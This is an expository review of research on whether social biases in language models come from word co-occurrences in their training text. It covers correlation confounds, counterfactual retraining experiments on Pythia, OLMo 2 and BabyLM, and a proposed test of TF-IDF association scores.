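A correlation of 0.8 between a corpus and a model does not by itself show that the model learned its bias from that corpus, because the two may have a common cause. Most plumbers are men, so almost any large English corpus will contain more male plumbers than female ones. A model trained on one corpus will therefore correlate with many others. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion correlated with LAION-400M about as well as the CLIP model did, even though it was trained on parts of a larger dataset, LAION-5B. The two datasets probably have similar content, but the correlation doesn't show which of them the model learned from.

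We can estimate how much a common cause contributes. Suppose that both the corpus and the model correlate at 0.7 with the real share of women in each occupation. This is a realistic figure for a corpus, since Valentini and colleagues found 0.69 for Wikipedia. If the real share were the only thing linking the corpus and the model, we would expect them to correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A correlation of 0.8 is well above that. The partial correlation measures what is left after accounting for the real share:

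(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here 1 is the corpus, 2 is the model and 3 is the real share. The partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.61. The model in this example follows the corpus more closely than employment alone would explain, but less closely than 0.8 suggests. *How far can bias go?* has all three sets of figures for its 220 occupations, so it would be a good paper to check this way. But the partial correlation would not rule out that the model learned the associations from other text with the same quirks as Dolma.

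Words can also be associated with a gender indirectly, as "nurse" is linked to women through "midwife". Words with many direct links to one gender are likely to have many indirect ones too, so a study that counts only direct links will attribute the effects of both to the direct ones. Girrbach and colleagues name indirect co-occurrence as one influence that their straight-line prediction leaves out. Repairing a corpus by deleting every sentence with both "nurse" and "she" might therefore leave much of the model's association intact.

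Measuring the corpus and the model's output with the same tool can also inflate the correlation between them. *How far can bias go?* used the same gendered words to classify Dolma and the model's texts, including "father", which can also mean a priest. If text about some occupations mentions priests more often, those occupations will look more male in both, even though the word doesn't refer to the person doing the job. In the image study, the model InternVL3-2B helped label the gender of people in the training images and also labelled the pictures from Stable Diffusion. If it tends to mistake long-haired men for women, "guitarist" could look too female in both sets of images. Using separate word lists or labelling tools for the corpus and the model would show how much of the correlation comes from such shared errors.

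The correlation also depends on which words are compared. A list with extreme cases like "homemaker" and "plumber" usually gives a higher correlation than a list of occupations with similar shares of women, even if the model is equally accurate on both. Girrbach and colleagues found weaker correlations on a second list, which included more adjectives and other general words that often have nothing to do with people. Many of the context words in FineWeb's tables, such as "love", "good" and "police", are also general words, so the high correlations for social categories may not apply to them.

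## What happens when the training text is changed

Correlations can't rule out a common cause, so some researchers change the text, train the model again and see whether its bias changes. If the two versions of the text differ only in that edit, and repeated runs give the same result, the edit must have caused the change in bias.

Comparing models trained on two existing corpora wouldn't work as well, because the corpora differ in so many ways. If a model trained on FineWeb-Edu linked "woman" to "dating" less strongly than a model trained on FineWeb, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

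Training two large models from scratch is expensive. It is cheaper to start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeat only a stretch of the training that followed. To do this, researchers need the original data in its original order, because the order alone can affect a model's bias, and the saved state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. Few developers publish all of this.

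### Swapping pronouns late in training

The Pythia models meet these requirements. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the total) for four of the models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They changed only the masculine pronouns in the text, making them feminine. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did the same for the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

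The models were tested on WinoBias with questions such as whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian" in a sentence. A score of 1 means the model always prefers the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The swap in the training text lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones.

The second test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model gives a stereotyping sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyping version of it. Bias also fell on this test at every model size, most clearly in the larger models. The models did about as well as before on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, so the swap had not simply damaged them.

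The paper shows these changes in graphs but doesn't state their size. Larger models seemed less biased on one test, Winobias, but more biased on the other, CrowS-Pairs.

Part of the Winobias result may be a general preference for "her". If half the questions have "her" as the stereotyped answer, a model that always chooses "her" scores 0.5 and looks unbiased, whatever it has learned about jobs. A preference for "her" doesn't explain why the largest model fell below 0.5. To score below 0.5 on an evenly split test, it would have to choose "him" for some female-stereotyped jobs, although the edited text contained hardly any masculine pronouns.

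The swap also changed representation and association at the same time. It made feminine pronouns far more common overall. It also removed the difference between jobs, because almost every pronoun near "mechanic" became feminine, as most near "nurse" probably already were. Other researchers can still test the results further because some of the altered models are public, including the one on the model card *pythia intervention 70m deduped*.

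### Editing only the relevant documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower edit to the training text of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a newer version of OLMo. They used 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The sentences in a pair differ only in the gender of the pronoun, and the model has to choose which profession the pronoun refers to.

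1. Select the pairs where the model answers correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other one.
2. In the stretch of training text just before that checkpoint, find the documents that contain both a profession from those pairs and a pronoun of the stereotyped gender.
3. Change all the pronouns of that gender in those documents to the other gender. A grammar program decides, for example, whether "his" should become "her" or "hers".
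4. Go back to the checkpoint before that stretch and train on the edited text, three times.

They ran separate experiments for male- and female-stereotyped professions.

| Professions | Model | Biased pairs | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped | 1B | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Male-stereotyped | 7B | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Female-stereotyped | 1B | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
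| Female-stereotyped | 7B | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias, measured as the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, fell in all four experiments. The smaller model started with more bias and had the larger drop. As with Pythia, the paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

This is better evidence that co-occurrence affects bias than the Pythia experiment provides. The sentence supplies the pronoun and the model chooses the profession, so a general preference for "her" wouldn't directly produce the result. The edit also used the same kind of co-occurrence as FineWeb's analysis, since a profession and a pronoun only had to appear in the same document, not refer to the same person.

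Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same training on the same text gave slightly different models, which they attribute to how the work is split across processors. They had also selected pairs on which the model was biased at one checkpoint, so some of that bias would probably disappear in any new run. They therefore retrained on the original text as well, and compared those runs with the runs on edited text.

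The edit still changed more than the association between professions and gender. In the BERT corpus described earlier, male words of all kinds make up 1.83% of the text. If OLMo 2's text is similar, changing 0.6% of tokens is equivalent to changing about a third of its male words, and an even larger share of its masculine pronouns. Mentions of women therefore became more common in the text as a whole, not just near the selected professions.

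### How much recent co-occurrence explains

A parallel experiment on facts shows more clearly how much depends on recent co-occurrence. Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that OLMo 2 first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards, such as Paris being the capital of France. In the training text just before that checkpoint, they replaced every document that mentioned both names in the fact with an unrelated document, which affected 0.5 to 4.7% of documents.

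Recent co-occurrences were only part of the reason the models learned these facts. If they had been the only reason, accuracy should have dropped to the level of always guessing the most common answer for each type of question, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that level, depending on the model and the stretch of training.

Replacing every document that mentioned either name did bring accuracy down to the level of guessing, but those were 17 to 44% of the documents. In the opposite experiment, the researchers moved documents with both names into an earlier stretch of training, and the models learned more of the facts early. Neither kind of edit had much effect on facts that the researchers hadn't targeted. The paper describes no similar control for the gender experiment, such as sentences about professions whose documents the researchers left unchanged.

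The remaining knowledge could have come from earlier training, or from chains of documents that link two names even though no single document mentions both. Stereotypes probably have even more indirect sources than facts about capital cities do. For example, text can link "nurse" to women through "midwife".

Both experiments used short stretches from early in training and tested the model immediately afterwards. We don't know whether the drop in gender bias would have lasted through the rest of training on unedited text, or how large it would have been if the researchers had edited the whole corpus.

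### Cheap tests on small models

With a small model, researchers can edit the whole corpus and train from scratch. Trhlik and colleagues did this with a BabyLM and its corpus of 100 million words. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT. They measured bias by averaging scores from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test of stereotypes, and used three other tests for grammar and basic world knowledge.

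| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clear drop | Slower learning, but almost as good in the end |
| Control: duplicate as many random sentences | Small drop | Same as above |
| Remove toxic and hateful sentences | Large drop | Slightly worse |
| Control: remove as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller change | Same as above |
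| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Small drop | Slightly better |
| Randomly change the gender or race of people in the text | Larger drop than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

Repetition is unlikely to explain why adding gender-swapped copies reduced bias. The copies balanced the corpus but also repeated text, making it 59% larger. Duplicating random sentences as a control had little effect on bias. The results for gender-swapped copies were also similar across four runs with different random starting points.

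The findings on toxicity are harder to interpret. Removing toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus, reduced bias much more than having Llama-3.3-70B rewrite them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases. But they had also told Llama to keep the meaning, so a sentence that demeaned women may still have done so in politer words. Toxic sentences probably also mention women and minorities more often than random sentences. If so, removing toxic sentences changes how often these groups appear, which the control doesn't account for.

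The last edit in the table reproduces a much larger experiment. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) introduced a model that rewrites text by changing the demographic identity of a person in it, and found that training on the rewritten text made models fairer without making them less accurate. Trhlik and colleagues got similar results with about 800 times less computing. Their rewriting changed 85% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender, and over a quarter of all passages included a non-binary person afterward. Changes this broad hardly isolate the effect of one association, but the result suggests that tests using little computing can predict the direction of a larger experiment.

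They also compared the small model with BERT across several methods that reduce bias during later training or in a finished model. The two models' changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98, but this figure overstates the evidence. It is a canonical correlation, which uses the combination of measures that matches best, and there were only about eight methods. With so few, even unrelated models would often have a correlation above 0.6.

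BabyLMs have another drawback for studying document-level associations. The model learned to fill in missing words in passages of at most 128 tokens, so it couldn't directly learn a link between words at opposite ends of a 600-word page. FineWeb's analysis counts such links, and a model trained on longer sequences might learn them. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then confirming those methods on larger models.

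All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the evidence concerns gender, usually treated as male or female. None of the experiments tested a specific association with religion or age.

### Lower scores don't guarantee less bias

Editing the training text can remove an association from the counts without removing it from the model. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) showed this for models that classify sentences in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. In one dataset, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label, so a model can learn to guess the label from that word alone. The researchers gave more weight to unusual examples until thousands of words were more evenly spread across the labels.

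This worked on three of the four datasets, but models trained on two of those three still did clearly better on examples with the usual labels. One possible reason is that the new weights made two-word phrases less evenly spread. In the dataset with "nobody", the average imbalance for phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122, so a model could relearn the old associations from phrases. Learning labels for short texts differs from predicting the next token, but pretraining text contains at least as many phrases that could preserve an association.

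A score can also be a poor guide to which documents to edit. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2018) measured how strongly embeddings linked men with science and women with the arts. It then used two methods to choose ten documents to delete from a small version of Wikipedia. The first recalculated the bias from positive PMI without each document. The second used influence functions to estimate how removing each document would change the trained embeddings.

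Deleting the ten documents chosen with PMI reduced the bias by 4%, while deleting the ten chosen with influence functions reduced it by 40%. In a corpus of New York Times articles, however, bias measured with PMI had a correlation of about 0.85 with bias in the embeddings. A score can correlate closely with a model's bias and still be a poor way to find the documents responsible. Some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the science or arts words in the test but none of the words themselves.

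Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues comes closest to a TF-IDF edit. They used BM25, a search formula related to TF-IDF, to find the 1,000 documents most relevant to each of the exam-style questions that OLMo 2 had just learned to answer. Replacing these documents lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 percentage points, compared with 4 to 30 points for documents chosen by a neural search method. However, BM25 seems to select longer documents here, since its selections made up more of the text in every comparison, often over 60% more. That may explain part of its larger effect.

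BM25 scored whole documents against a question, whereas FineWeb's analysis scores single words against a group. None of the studies described here used the TF-IDF scores of words near a group's name to change the training text and then retrained a model.

### How to test TF-IDF scores

A good test would change a word's score for a group and leave the rest of the text as similar as possible. Deleting every page that contains both "jewish" and "dating" would change the score, but it would also make both words rarer. An analyst could avoid this by swapping group terms between pages.

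In the invented corpus, "dating" is in eight of the 20 "jewish" documents and two of the 20 "hindu" ones. Suppose we change "jewish" to "hindu" in three documents that contain "dating", and "hindu" to "jewish" in three that don't. "Dating" is then in five of the 20 documents for each term, so its difference score for "jewish" falls from 0.60 to zero, although "dating", "jewish" and "hindu" are each as common as before.

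1. Before training, choose pairs of group terms and context words with a wide range of difference scores. Include words that score high on TF-IDF but low on PMI, as "said" does in the invented corpus.
2. Exchange the group terms and recalculate the scores to confirm that they changed. Rekabsaz and colleagues made a similar check after adding gender-swapped text to a corpus, and found that their co-occurrence score responded more strongly than embedding similarity.
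3. Make a control version with as many exchanges, but only between pages that both contain the context word or both lack it. This leaves the association unchanged.
4. Train several models on each version, including the original, with the documents in the same order.
5. Give the models openings that differ only in the group term, and compare the probabilities of the context words.

The test in the last step should closely match what the edit changed. Görge and colleagues found that their cleaned data made no consistent difference on standard benchmarks, but had a stronger effect on a simple test designed to measure their changes. The analyst should also use base models, because *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that post-training can shift gender associations by more than the gender balance of the post-training text would explain.

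As a second measure, the analyst could score the model's generated text with TF-IDF, as *Purdah and Patriarchy* did, and see whether "dating" still stands out for "jewish". *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) fitted a line between words' bias scores in the training text and in the text a model generated, and used the slope to judge whether the model amplified the bias. The analyst could fit a similar line between the change in each word's score and the change in the model. If changes in PMI predicted the model's behaviour better than changes in TF-IDF did, that would be a good reason to prefer PMI.

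The same design could test the counting window. One set of edits would change pages where the two words are in the same sentence, and another would change pages where they are hundreds of words apart. If only the first set affected the model, whole-document counts would include many links that models don't learn.

Swapping one group's name for another works better on some pages than on others. An advertisement for "Jewish singles" still makes sense if "Jewish" is changed to "Hindu", but an article about Passover doesn't. In the article, the swap would also make words like "synagogue" co-occur with "Hindu", so the analyst should leave such articles out or measure those words too.

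Four training runs on each of three versions of the text would take about 360 GPU-hours, assuming each run needs as much compute as a BabyLM run. The BabyLM corpus would be enough for a first test on gender, but Jewish terms occur only about 8,000 times in it, and few of those are likely to be near "dating". Testing FineWeb's strongest association would require a larger sample of web text and a model that can process longer passages.
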